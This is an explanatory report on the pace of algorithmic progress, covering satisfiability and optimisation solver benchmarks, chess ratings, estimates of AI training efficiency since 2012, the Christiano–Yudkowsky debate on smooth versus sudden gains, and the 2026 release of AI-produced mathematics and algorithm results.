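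Researchers have held a competition for these solvers every year or two since 2002. Grace used the results from 2007, 2009 and 2011, which contain 190,074 timings on 3,015 problems. All entrants in a given year ran on the same kind of machine, which did not change between 2007 and 2009. Of the industrial and handwritten problems, 189 appeared in two consecutive competitions and had a solution time in both. For each one, Grace divided the best time in the later competition by the best time in the earlier one, then averaged the ratios so that slow problems would not dominate.

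After two years the problems took 35% less time on average, or 19% less per year. But the ratios of new to old solving time for individual problems were spread almost evenly between zero and one, and a few problems took two to ten times longer than before. The average therefore hardly helps predict how much faster a particular problem will be solved. The average improvement also varied, from 13% a year in the first period to 36% in the second. The 2011 machines were newer, but Grace thought the difference was probably too large for hardware to explain.

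Grace's headline range of 5 to 15% is lower than most of these detailed results. The yearly reduction for randomly generated problems was 12% for easier ones and 29% for harder ones. The organisers replace these problems every time so that nobody can tune a solver to them.

Grace also warned that measured qualities may improve faster than unmeasured ones. Because people tend to write about fast-improving problems, competitions planned in advance are better evidence than comparisons made afterwards. The researcher João Marques-Silva, for example, compiled a list of problems to illustrate how fast satisfiability solvers had improved. One took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994, 0.11 seconds in 1996 and 0.01 seconds in 2001. The yearly doubling in integer programming is open to the same doubt, because the field attracted attention after its solvers had become much faster.

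### Chess ratings before and after 2008

Chess programs play one another, and rating lists convert the results into Elo points. A program rated 50 points above its opponent should score about 57%, and one rated 200 points above it about 76%. From 1985 to 2007, the top rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list rose fairly smoothly by about 50 points a year. A rule of thumb among enthusiasts is that doubling the processor's speed adds 60 points. If speed doubled every two years, hardware accounted for about 30 of the 50 points gained each year.

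Progress then stopped being smooth, and nearly all the gains between 2006 and 2013 came in a single jump in 2008, when a new version of the program Rybka took the lead. The Swedish list moved to faster computers at the same time, which could have caused the jump by itself, but Grace found similar jumps on two other lists that had kept the same hardware. On one of those lists, the top program changed fourteen times, and only two of those changes raised the top rating much.

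On equal hardware, the best chess program of 2013 was 256 rating points stronger than the best of 2006. Software improvements added about 37 points a year, up from perhaps 20 to 25 previously. A forecaster in 2007 could have extended the trend and roughly predicted the total gain over the next seven years, but would have been wrong about the gain in almost every individual year.

### Thirty years of optimisation software

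Optimisation solvers provide some of the best data because researchers can run old versions on a modern computer. The speedups below exclude hardware gains and cover both linear programs and integer programs, which require whole-number quantities. CPLEX and Gurobi are commercial solvers.

| Software compared | Period | Average speedup | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Linear programs* | | | |
| CPLEX | 1988–2004 | 3,300 | 66% |
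| Best solvers available | 2001–2020 | 9 | 12% |
| *Integer programs* | | | |
| CPLEX 1.2 to 11.0, version by version | 1991–2007 | 29,530 | 90% |
| CPLEX 1.2 to 11.0, directly | 1991–2007 | 68 | 30% |
| CPLEX 5.0 to 8.0 | 1997–2002 | 12 | 64% |
| CPLEX 8.0 to 12.5 | 2002–2012 | 4.7 | 17% |
| Gurobi 1.0 to 7.0 | 2009–2017 | 43 | 60% |
| Best solvers available | 2001–2020 | 50 | 22% |

Bixby's *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012) gives the first figure for linear programs, and his *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) gives the version-by-version figures. The other figures appear in *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020*, which also reviews earlier studies.

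Two of the rows compare the same pair of CPLEX versions, yet one speedup is more than 400 times the other. Bixby multiplied together the gains from each version to the next. The direct comparison ran the oldest and newest versions with a limit of 30,000 seconds per problem. CPLEX 1.2 solved 15% of the problems in that time, while version 11.0 solved 67%. The limit cut off the old solver's longest runs, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Grace's yearly doubling is based on Bixby's tests. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* points out that Bixby ran the company that sells Gurobi and had an incentive to show large gains, although the time limit made the measured gains smaller.

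The rate did not stay constant either. If the twelvefold gain in integer programming from 1997 to 2002 had continued at the same pace, the next ten years would have brought a further 144-fold gain. The measured gain was 4.7-fold, about thirty times smaller, though this figure is too low because the older version ran out of time on a quarter of the problems.

Specialists in linear programming made the opposite mistake. By the early 1980s, after nearly forty years of work, they generally thought that the simplex algorithm, the standard method, was unlikely to improve much more. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a rival approach that was fast in theory and usable in practice. It led to a new class of methods and revived work on the simplex algorithm, and the solver CPLEX became 3,300 times faster in sixteen years. In 2017 Bixby reported that there had been little progress since 2004.

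Another change, the use of graphics processors, was hard to foresee even in 2020, when no leading solver used them. These chips work best on dense tables of numbers, and the tables in optimisation problems are mostly zeros. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that solvers now use them increasingly well for linear programs. Competition has also grown: according to *An overview of mathematical programming solvers*, Chinese companies have launched at least five solvers since 2019, and some already rank near the top of the standard benchmarks.

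### Old solvers on new machines

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) separated the effect of hardware from that of algorithms by running old and modern satisfiability solvers on old and modern computers. It tested three solvers from each generation, each on 200 problems with a limit of 15 minutes per problem. The table gives the average number solved.

| | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
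|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one, but the two combinations tie at 124 if we count every problem that at least one of the three solvers could solve. The interaction between hardware and algorithms had a larger effect. Better hardware alone added 27 problems and better algorithms alone added 41, but together they added 138, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

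Individual solvers varied a lot. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old machine and only 76 on the new one. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition, solved fewer problems on the old machine than either of the other modern solvers, perhaps because its developers had tuned it for modern hardware. Fichte and colleagues caution that other solvers or problems might give different results.

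Algorithms account for a larger share of the progress in integer programming. Bixby calculated that 2017 software on a 1991 machine would be about 300 times faster than 1991 software on a 2017 machine. From 2001 to 2020, hardware became an estimated 20 times faster, or 4.3 doublings. Algorithms added 3.2 doublings for linear programs (73% as many as hardware) and 5.6 for integer programs (131%). The figure for linear programs falls within Grace's range of 50 to 100%, but the figure for integer programs is above it.

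### Why many small gains add up to a smooth curve

An integer programming solver first ignores the requirement that answers be whole numbers. If the best plan calls for 3.5 trucks, the solver splits the problem into one case with at most three trucks and another with at least four. It splits those cases again where necessary, and discards any case that cannot beat the best whole-number plan found so far. Separate parts of the program reduce the number of cases by removing redundant variables at the start, adding constraints that exclude fractional answers, and looking for good plans early. Developers can improve any of these parts without waiting for a breakthrough in the others.

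The gains multiply, so their logarithms add up, and random variations partly cancel out, as they do across a pool of algorithm families. If gains of equal size arrive in a Poisson process, then

typical error / expected progress = 1 / √(expected number of gains)

where progress means the logarithm of the speedup.

Suppose a solver receives fifty gains a year on average, each of 2%. The expected yearly speedup is 1.02^50, or about 2.7 times. The number of gains will usually fall between 39 and 62, which gives a speedup between 2.2 and 3.4 times. Over ten years, the average yearly speedup varies less and will usually be between 2.5 and 2.9 times.

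Suppose another program improves only through tenfold breakthroughs that come once every thirty years on average. In any one year, there is a 97% chance of no progress. Over a decade, there is a 72% chance of no progress, a 24% chance of a tenfold speedup and a 4% chance of a hundredfold speedup or more.

This program also improves more slowly, by about 8% a year on average, but that is not why it is hard to forecast. Four 2% gains a year would produce the same average rate, and we could still usefully forecast that they would usually produce a speedup of between 1.8 and 2.7 times over a decade.

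Real solvers improve less smoothly than the example with fifty gains. The six versions of Gurobi released between 2009 and 2017 were 2.2, 1.9, 1.3, 1.7, 1.9 and 2.5 times as fast as the versions before them. On a logarithmic scale, the gains vary by about 36% of their average. Under the formula, we would expect this much variation if each version contained about eight equal gains of roughly 8% each. Six versions are too few for a precise estimate, and the releases were not evenly spaced.

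The gains are not fully independent either. When one part of the solver removes some variables, another part may be able to remove more, so two features can achieve more together than separately. Features can also overlap, so when developers switch one off, the others often make up part of the loss. If gains rise and fall together, the total varies more than the formula implies.

### When a few gains make up most of the total

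Averaging works badly if the gains are very unequal. A rough measure of how many gains really count is

effective number = 1 / (sum of the squared shares)

where each share is one gain's part of the total progress on a logarithmic scale. Fifty equal gains have an effective number of 50. If one large gain supplies half the total and fifty small ones split the other half, the effective number is only 3.9. The total is then about as unpredictable as if it depended on four gains, however many small ones developers add.

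In matrix multiplication, four of the eighteen steps in the record account for 89% of the fall in the exponent from 3 to 9/4. The computer chess lists from 2006 to 2013 depend almost entirely on one program. CPLEX's progress peaked in 1994 and again in 1998. Bixby attributes the first peak to a mature version of one form of the simplex algorithm and the second to a "theoretical backlog".

A forecaster might have anticipated the second peak. Mathematicians had been publishing ways to exclude fractional answers since the 1950s, but the commercial programs made little use of them and kept largely the same design from the mid-1970s until 1998. Anyone who had tested the published ideas could have estimated how much they would help, but not when a company would add them to its program. Most theoretical records can't be anticipated this way, because the idea and the record appear in the same paper.

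A smooth average can also hide sudden progress on individual problems. Solvers from around 2001 could not solve 149 of the 240 integer problems in a 2017 benchmark within 24 hours, even on a modern computer. The solvers of 2020 took 104 seconds on average. *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020* describes a common sequence in which a better algorithm first makes a problem solvable, algorithms and hardware then make it steadily faster to solve, and eventually only hardware helps. At first, no solver could solve one very large linear program made public in 2008. In 2009 one solver took 139 days to solve it, and modern software and hardware later cut that to 16.5 hours.

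### Christiano and Yudkowsky on jumps

In 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, debated whether AI would improve gradually or suddenly. Christiano expected fairly continuous progress. He argued that when many people work in a field, they find the available improvements quickly, and that a new technology usually starts out worse than the old one, so observers can watch it catch up. Yudkowsky expected something more like a phase transition around human-level AI, which earlier trends would not reveal. They disagreed mainly about how likely an abrupt change was, since Christiano still gave a 10 to 20% chance to a scenario as abrupt as Yudkowsky's.

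In a later exchange about algorithms, Christiano guessed that, on a logarithmic scale, about 10% of progress on problems people care about comes in big jumps and 90% in relatively smooth improvements. What counts as smooth depends on how many people work on the problem. Christiano was thinking of fields such as combinatorial optimisation and constraint satisfaction, which include the solvers described here, but admitted to not knowing these fields deeply.

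The solver data mostly support Christiano. Gurobi's largest gain, a factor of 2.5, accounted for about a quarter of its progress over eight years, measured on a log scale, and was probably a bundle of smaller improvements. The peaks of 1994 and 1998 suggest that jumps supplied more than 10% of CPLEX's progress, though calculating the exact share would require a rule for what counts as a jump.

Matrix multiplication, which looks like strong counterevidence, hardly bears on Christiano's estimate because the estimate concerns inputs that ordinary computers can handle. Some of the textbook problems are better counterexamples. All the progress on the maximum subarray problem, for example, came in three large jumps. But these came soon after the problem first appeared, which is consistent with Christiano's claim that people tend to find a fairly good algorithm quickly and then make slow progress.

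The evidence from games supports Yudkowsky more. The chess jump of 2008 followed decades of steady gains in a field with several competing programs. Yudkowsky argued that Christiano's view should also have made AlphaGo surprising. AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, after decades in which Go programs had gained about a stone a year. Christiano noted that Go had received much less development effort than chess, and Grace had found that individuals, pairs and university groups wrote most Go programs. A large company could therefore make a jump in Go more easily than in a crowded field.

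Critics replied that it is too easy to choose a field's boundaries in hindsight. The Wright brothers had few competitors in powered aeroplanes, but more people were working on flight in general, including balloons and airships. Widening the boundary makes progress look smoother for the same reason that adding problems to a benchmark does. If a few inventions have far larger effects than all the others, widening it may also hide the jump that matters most.

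The smooth solver curves are therefore good evidence about the average over many tasks but weak evidence about any single ability. Anyone who needed an answer to one of the 149 unsolved problems saw no progress for years, until a solver could find it in minutes.

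## Training efficiency of AI models since 2012

The computation needed to train an AI model to a given level of performance has also fallen quickly and, on average, smoothly. An AI model is a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, a developer feeds it examples and adjusts the parameters until its answers improve, which can take 10^26 arithmetic operations or more. Training efficiency describes how little computation a developer needs to reach a given level of performance, so it doubles if a new method reaches that level with half the operations. Most estimates of the gain include improvements in training data as well as algorithms.

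Researchers have to measure gains in training efficiency by training models, or collect published results, because they can't derive these gains mathematically as they can for sorting algorithms.

### Estimates from 2020 to 2026

In 2020 Hernandez and Brown re-ran well-known image classifiers and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. By 2019 the most efficient one needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Efficiency improved much faster on a test of English–French translation, where a model from 2017 matched one from 2014 with 61 times less computation.

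According to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted equations to published results in 2022 and found that the computation needed for image classification halved every nine months. At that rate, efficiency would improve about 650-fold over seven years, fifteen times the gain Hernandez and Brown had measured in the same field.

Ho and colleagues adapted the method to language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. They started from a formula for the loss, L, which measures how badly a model predicts:

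L = A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. The other letters on the right are constants set by the fit. To allow for better algorithms, N is multiplied by exp(g₁t) and D by exp(g₂t), where t is the number of years since a reference date. A later model then counts as larger than it is, and its training text as longer. The fit gives the growth rates g₁ and g₂ that best explain why later models predict better than earlier ones of the same size. Training takes about 6ND operations, so the computation needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (g₁ + g₂) years.

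From 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Compounded over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, that interval implies a total efficiency gain of between about 190-fold and 17 million-fold. Their central extrapolation was 22,000-fold, but they observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data.

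Most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, which makes long trends hard to measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training computation) + b

where k is the benefit of extra computation and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from Meta's LLaMA models, because each family contains several sizes that Meta trained in the same way. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The result is very sensitive to k. Taken one at a time, the three LLaMA families gave yearly gains of 5, 4 and 20 times, and the full range runs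 from 1 (no progress) to 50.

| Published | Estimate by | Models | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Hernandez and Brown | image classifiers | 1.7 times |
| 2022 | Erdil and Besiroglu | image classifiers | 2.5 times |
| 2024 | Ho and colleagues | language models | 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.3) |
| December 2025 | Ho and colleagues | language models | 6 times (1 to 50) |

The studies measure different abilities, and only the last one includes some of the gains from training after the main phase, so the rising figures don't prove that progress sped up. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the first author of both language-model papers, gave a personal best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold.

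In December 2026 Anthropic reported that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that this total includes the later stages of training. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the computation behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Kaplan (2026), another co-founder, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities, although computing power remained "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

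Outside researchers often have to guess how much computation a recent model used, and overestimates can distort the yearly rates of efficiency improvement. If a guess is three times too high, the model looks a third as efficient as it is. The same error for older models would leave the rate unchanged, so the estimated rate is too low only if the overestimates have grown over time. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though Anthropic can't see their figures. If so, a single rate for the whole industry averages over developers with quite different methods.

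### Where a 22,000-fold gain came from

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to attribute the 22,000-fold gain to individual changes. The most important was the move from LSTMs to Transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language models before 2017, reads text token by token and carries information forward in a fixed-size memory. A Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, uses a mechanism called attention to let each token draw directly on all earlier ones.

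One study began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. It put older versions of components, such as the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the parameters) and the method of marking each token's position, back into a small modern Transformer and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components had reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two each.

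All the changes together, including the move from the LSTM, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. These raised the total gain to about 76 times, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

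Much of the missing gain appeared when they trained models of different sizes. For both designs, the part of the loss that training can remove fell as a power of the computation, C:

LSTM: 39.7 × C^−0.067

Transformer: 86.2 × C^−0.093

Setting the two losses equal gives the computation an LSTM needs to match a Transformer. The ratio of the LSTM's computation to the Transformer's grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, where C is the Transformer's computation. Each tenfold increase in C therefore multiplies the ratio by about 2.4. In the experiments, the ratio was 7.9 at one level of loss and 29 at a lower one.

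A gain like this, which grows with the size of the training run, is called scale-dependent. Most later refinements were not scale-dependent. A Transformer without the main changes made since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093, so those changes saved roughly the same proportion of compute at every scale.

The other large gain that depends on scale came from correcting a mistake. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published rules for dividing extra computation between a larger model and more training text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. With a hundred times more computation, the model would be 29 times larger and the text 3.5 times longer under the 2020 rules, whereas both would grow tenfold under the 2022 rules. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the correction reduces the computation needed by a factor of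 about 1.2 at 10^20 operations and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable model of 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 times | 100% |

The effective number of gains here is only about 1.8 by the measure used above for solvers. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of perhaps 20 times at 10^16 operations, less than the 32 times they expect from ten years of Moore's law. A university group with a small budget would have seen much slower algorithmic progress than a large company did.

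The total gain depends on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations, so the results for 2023 are about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Varying the gap between the two exponents by 25% gives total gains ranging from 485 to 35,860 times. LSTMs might also scale better if they were tuned as carefully as Transformers. But the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain in every variant that Gundlach and colleagues tried, so the finding that a few changes dominate is more reliable than the figure of 3,360.

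### How one discovery can look like steady progress

Progress on solver benchmarks looks smooth because many small gains average out. Progress in language models can look equally smooth with hardly any new discoveries, because their training budgets grew about fourfold each year.

Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers had adopted the mixture-of-experts Transformer and then changed only the size of their training runs, its efficiency relative to an LSTM would still have grown by about 63% a year, or nineteenfold over six years. Relative to an ordinary Transformer, the same models would have shown a constant twofold advantage. The estimated rate of progress therefore depends on which older method serves as the baseline, and a high rate in the past need not mean that anyone has improved on current models.

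The equation that Ho and colleagues used in 2024 smooths the record further, because it assumes a constant rate of improvement and so spreads any jump over the whole period. When they let the rate change once, at the start of 2017, the year of the Transformer, they estimated much faster progress afterwards. The estimated rate changed little with other cutoff years, and they did not consider the 2017 result strong evidence of an acceleration. They also estimated that the Transformer brought only a 7.2-fold gain, about a fifth of the total on a log scale, because their equation makes its advantage nearly the same for small and large models. Most of its extra advantage in large models is therefore counted as general progress.

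In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) replies that AI companies probably compare each new model with their own methods from a year or less before, so budgets have had little time to grow. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match it, a gain of about 3.3 times. If the company instead tested the 2026 methods at its 2025 budget of 10^25, the 2025 methods might have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match them, a gain of 2.5 times. In this example, growing budgets inflate the estimate only a little. Checking whether the same is true of real models requires data that companies have mostly kept private, and Davidson asks them to publish it.

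### The paper, its adoption, or the compute that made it pay

Gains that depend on scale also make it unclear when a breakthrough happened. One example is multi-query attention, which Noam Shazeer proposed in 2019. As a Transformer generates text, it stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. Attention normally runs in several parallel copies, called heads, and each has its own keys and values. In multi-query attention, all the heads share one set, so a model with 64 heads stores 1/64 as many keys and values.

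The saving hardly matters for a small model. A model with 6 layers and 8 heads of 64 numbers each needs about 6 megabytes to store the keys and values for a 500-token text (at two bytes per number), and sharing reduces that to less than one. A model with 80 layers and 64 heads of 128 numbers each needs about 260 gigabytes for a 100,000-token text, which sharing reduces to about 4.

According to Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, multi-query attention made long texts practical but lowered the model's performance, and later variants recovered most of the loss. Meta's Llama 3 (2024) uses one such variant, in which small groups of heads share keys and values. In 2019, a test on a small model would have shown slightly worse predictions and a memory saving that nobody needed. Even at large scale, the benefit barely appears in estimates of training efficiency, because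 these are based on the number of operations and not on memory use.

We could date a scale-dependent breakthrough to its paper, its adoption, or the first training runs large enough to make it worthwhile. Developers adopted the Transformer soon after the 2017 paper, but its advantage kept growing. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that advantage at about 77 times at 2017 training budgets and several hundred times at 2023 budgets. The correct balance between model size and data mattered little until training runs became very large. Byrnes suggests this is one reason the 2020 mistake about that balance lasted two years. Another is that finding the mistake took many expensive training runs.

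Companies may also adopt the same idea at different times. In 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the capabilities of its best models began to rise about twice as fast. Anthropic's models sped up similarly only in late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that both companies may have taken the same step about a year apart. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues dates an industry-wide acceleration to April 2024, several months before reasoning models became common. But in simulations, their method reported an acceleration in 38% of the cases that contained none.

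Training budgets have grown fairly regularly, so someone who has measured how a known method scales can predict roughly when it will become worthwhile. Finding the right method early is harder. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a change with large benefits at scale may look modest or even harmful in small tests. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the opposite problem, the many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

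### Objections to the exponential estimates

Later models have generally been trained with more computation, which makes it hard to separate the effect of computation from that of better methods. Anson Ho and colleagues acknowledged this problem in 2024. The researcher Parker Whitfill added that their equation assumes all developers have equally good methods at any one time. If the developers with the best methods also spend the most on computation, the estimated effect of computation is wrong, and efficiency could have grown up to nine times more slowly than estimated. Ho called this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". The LLaMA comparison in the 2025 paper avoids part of the problem because models within each family share the same methods, but it covers only three families.

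Another objection is that much of the progress comes from data. Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for whatever extra computation can't explain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by training small models with every combination of seven model recipes and seven text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, replacing the oldest text with the newest multiplied training efficiency by 12, and replacing the oldest recipe with the newest multiplied it by 3.7. Making both changes multiplied it by about 15 over six years, or 1.57 a year, rather than the 44 expected if the separate gains had compounded.

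Patel and Han warn that careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which can learn from poor text too. Many changes to the recipes were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible. Gains from data raise a separate problem for forecasters, because most of these collections were selected from the same crawl of the web, and the gains from better selection are limited.

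Matching an existing model is also easier than surpassing the best one. In distillation, a small model learns from the answers of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model BERT with 3% of the training computation, not counting the computation used to train BERT. Distillation reduces the computation needed to reach a known level of performance, but it doesn't let a developer with the same budget go beyond the best model so far. Ho and colleagues therefore left distilled models out of their estimate that training efficiency improves sixfold a year.

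Simple comparisons between models with similar performance can give absurd estimates of progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training computation. At that rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

Byrnes goes further and doubts that the algorithms themselves have improved exponentially. In Byrnes's rough accounting, better learning algorithms have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since the Transformer, or about 30% a year. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that the current rate was about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that this guess counts some gains twice. For example, if a company buys more chips, delays in passing data between them might cut the share of their capacity in use from 60% to 40%. If engineers then restore it to 60%, the company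 might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, although an outsider would see only more chips running at the usual 60%.

As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a program that trains a model about as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 for $73. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, so the cost fell by a factor of 600 in seven years, or by half every nine months. Byrnes suggests this could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the software to the chips and 8 from better data. If so, the drop is weaker support for the exponential estimates than it appears.

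Byrnes, who claims no expertise in training language models, first estimated the gain since the Transformer at three to five times, then raised it to ten times after readers objected. One reader listed many techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. A co-author of the paper replied that these techniques fell outside the period it studied, which ended in 2023. Others argued that small experiments would miss gains that appear only at scale, and that Amodei's figure described the current rate, which may be higher than the average since 2018.

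The critique is convincing for the years up to 2023, when budgets grew quickly and a few changes could account for most of the measured gain. It explains recent progress less well. Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training computation, and Anthropic's figures for 2026 are consistent with this. If a method's advantage depends on larger training runs, that advantage can't grow much while runs stay the same size, so better data, reasoning training or new algorithms must have contributed more.

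### Forecasting the rate and the next Transformer

The average rate is useful for forecasting if the forecast includes the rate's full uncertainty. Suppose a model takes 10^26 operations to train today. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a developer could match the model in two years with about 3 × 10^24 operations. The figure would be 2.5 × 10^25 with twofold yearly growth and 4 × 10^22 with fiftyfold growth. These last two figures differ by a factor of 625, although both rates lie within Ho's 80% interval. A forecast should also specify the size of the training runs, since a rate measured on large runs may not apply to small ones.

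The record is too short to predict when the next change as large as the Transformer will occur. The studies described here identify only one such change in the 14 years since 2012. If these changes follow a Poisson process, one event in 14 years is consistent with any rate from about 0.2% to 40% a year, so the chance of another within five years could be from 1% to 86%. A lower threshold would also count reasoning models, whose benefit Ho and a colleague estimate at about tenfold, but two events would still leave a very wide range.

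## The algorithms released on 6 October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all produced by an unreleased AI model. The results included the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication and algorithms faster than n log n for integer multiplication and the Fourier transform. Forecasters usually assume that the records in a pool of problems are broken independently of one another. The publication of so many results from one model on one day is strong evidence against that assumption.

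### What OpenAI published

The model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (The Express Tribune, 2026). Most of the figures below come from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), which examined the release four days later.

| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | about 4,000 | |
| Problems with a published result | 372 | 9% of those tried |
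| Solved in full | about 234 | 63% of the 372 |
| Solved in special cases | about 100 | 27% of the 372 |
| Complete proof checked in Lean | about 156 | 42% of the 372 |
| Settled by a counterexample | 78 | 21% of the 372 |

OpenAI had by then withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

The results were cheap. The average one took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of OpenAI's chatbot. Leech and colleagues put the cost of that computation very roughly at between $100 and $1,000. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. If failures cost as much as successes, all 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million. Aaronson's *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) estimates that, a month earlier, OpenAI had spent at least $15 million on one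 problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids.

Only some of the 372 problems concern algorithms. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson picked out the results that mattered most to theoretical computer science. Besides the records for matrices, whole numbers and the Fourier transform, they include two algorithms for matchings, which pair up linked points in a network so that no point belongs to two pairs. One finds the largest matching in nearly linear time. The other estimates, in polynomial time, how many matchings leave no point unpaired. Another result, L = BPL, shows that any problem a computer with very little memory can solve using random choices can also be solved without them, still using very little memory.

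Other results prove that no good algorithm exists. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to get even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives. Another proof shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. A forecaster has to count hardness proofs separately from algorithms, because an algorithm adds an entry to a record series and a hardness proof can end the series. Three days after the release, Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the results.

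### 3SUM and shortest paths

Big O Speedrun lists two records besides OpenAI's, both from Anthropic's model Claude. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) published them in early October in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*.

3SUM asks whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. Trying every triple takes about n³ steps, but sorting the list first cuts this to n². Take −7, −2, 1, 3, 6 and 8. If −7 is one of the three, the other two must add up to 7. Start with the two ends of the remaining list:

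- −2 + 8 = 6 is too small, so replace −2 with the next larger number.
- 1 + 8 = 9 is too large, so replace 8 with the next smaller number.
- 1 + 6 = 7 is right, so the answer is −7, 1 and 6.

Each failed check removes one number from the search, so a search takes at most about n checks. Repeating it for every starting number takes about n² checks. Decades of research had improved on this only by powers of log n.

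The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network. The textbook method takes the points one at a time and checks, for every pair, whether a detour through that point is shorter. If the road from A to B is 9 km, and the roads from A to C and from C to B are 3 km and 4 km, the detour through C replaces 9 with 7. For n points, the method makes n³ checks, or a billion for a thousand points. The best algorithm before October was faster only by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.

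Claude's algorithm solves 3SUM in n^1.9992 steps and shortest paths in n^2.9995, for whole numbers of moderate size. Others improved the 3SUM result within days. The last column shows the list length at which the saving halves the work, ignoring constant factors.

| Date in 2026 | Steps for 3SUM | List length that halves the work |
|---|---|---|
| Before October | n² | – |
| Early October | n^1.9992 | about 10^376 |
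| 10 October | n^1.995782 | about 10^71 |
| 11 October | n^1.962 | about 80 million |

The last length is realistic, but the constant factors are not: Alman and Vassilevska Williams call those in the original algorithm enormous.

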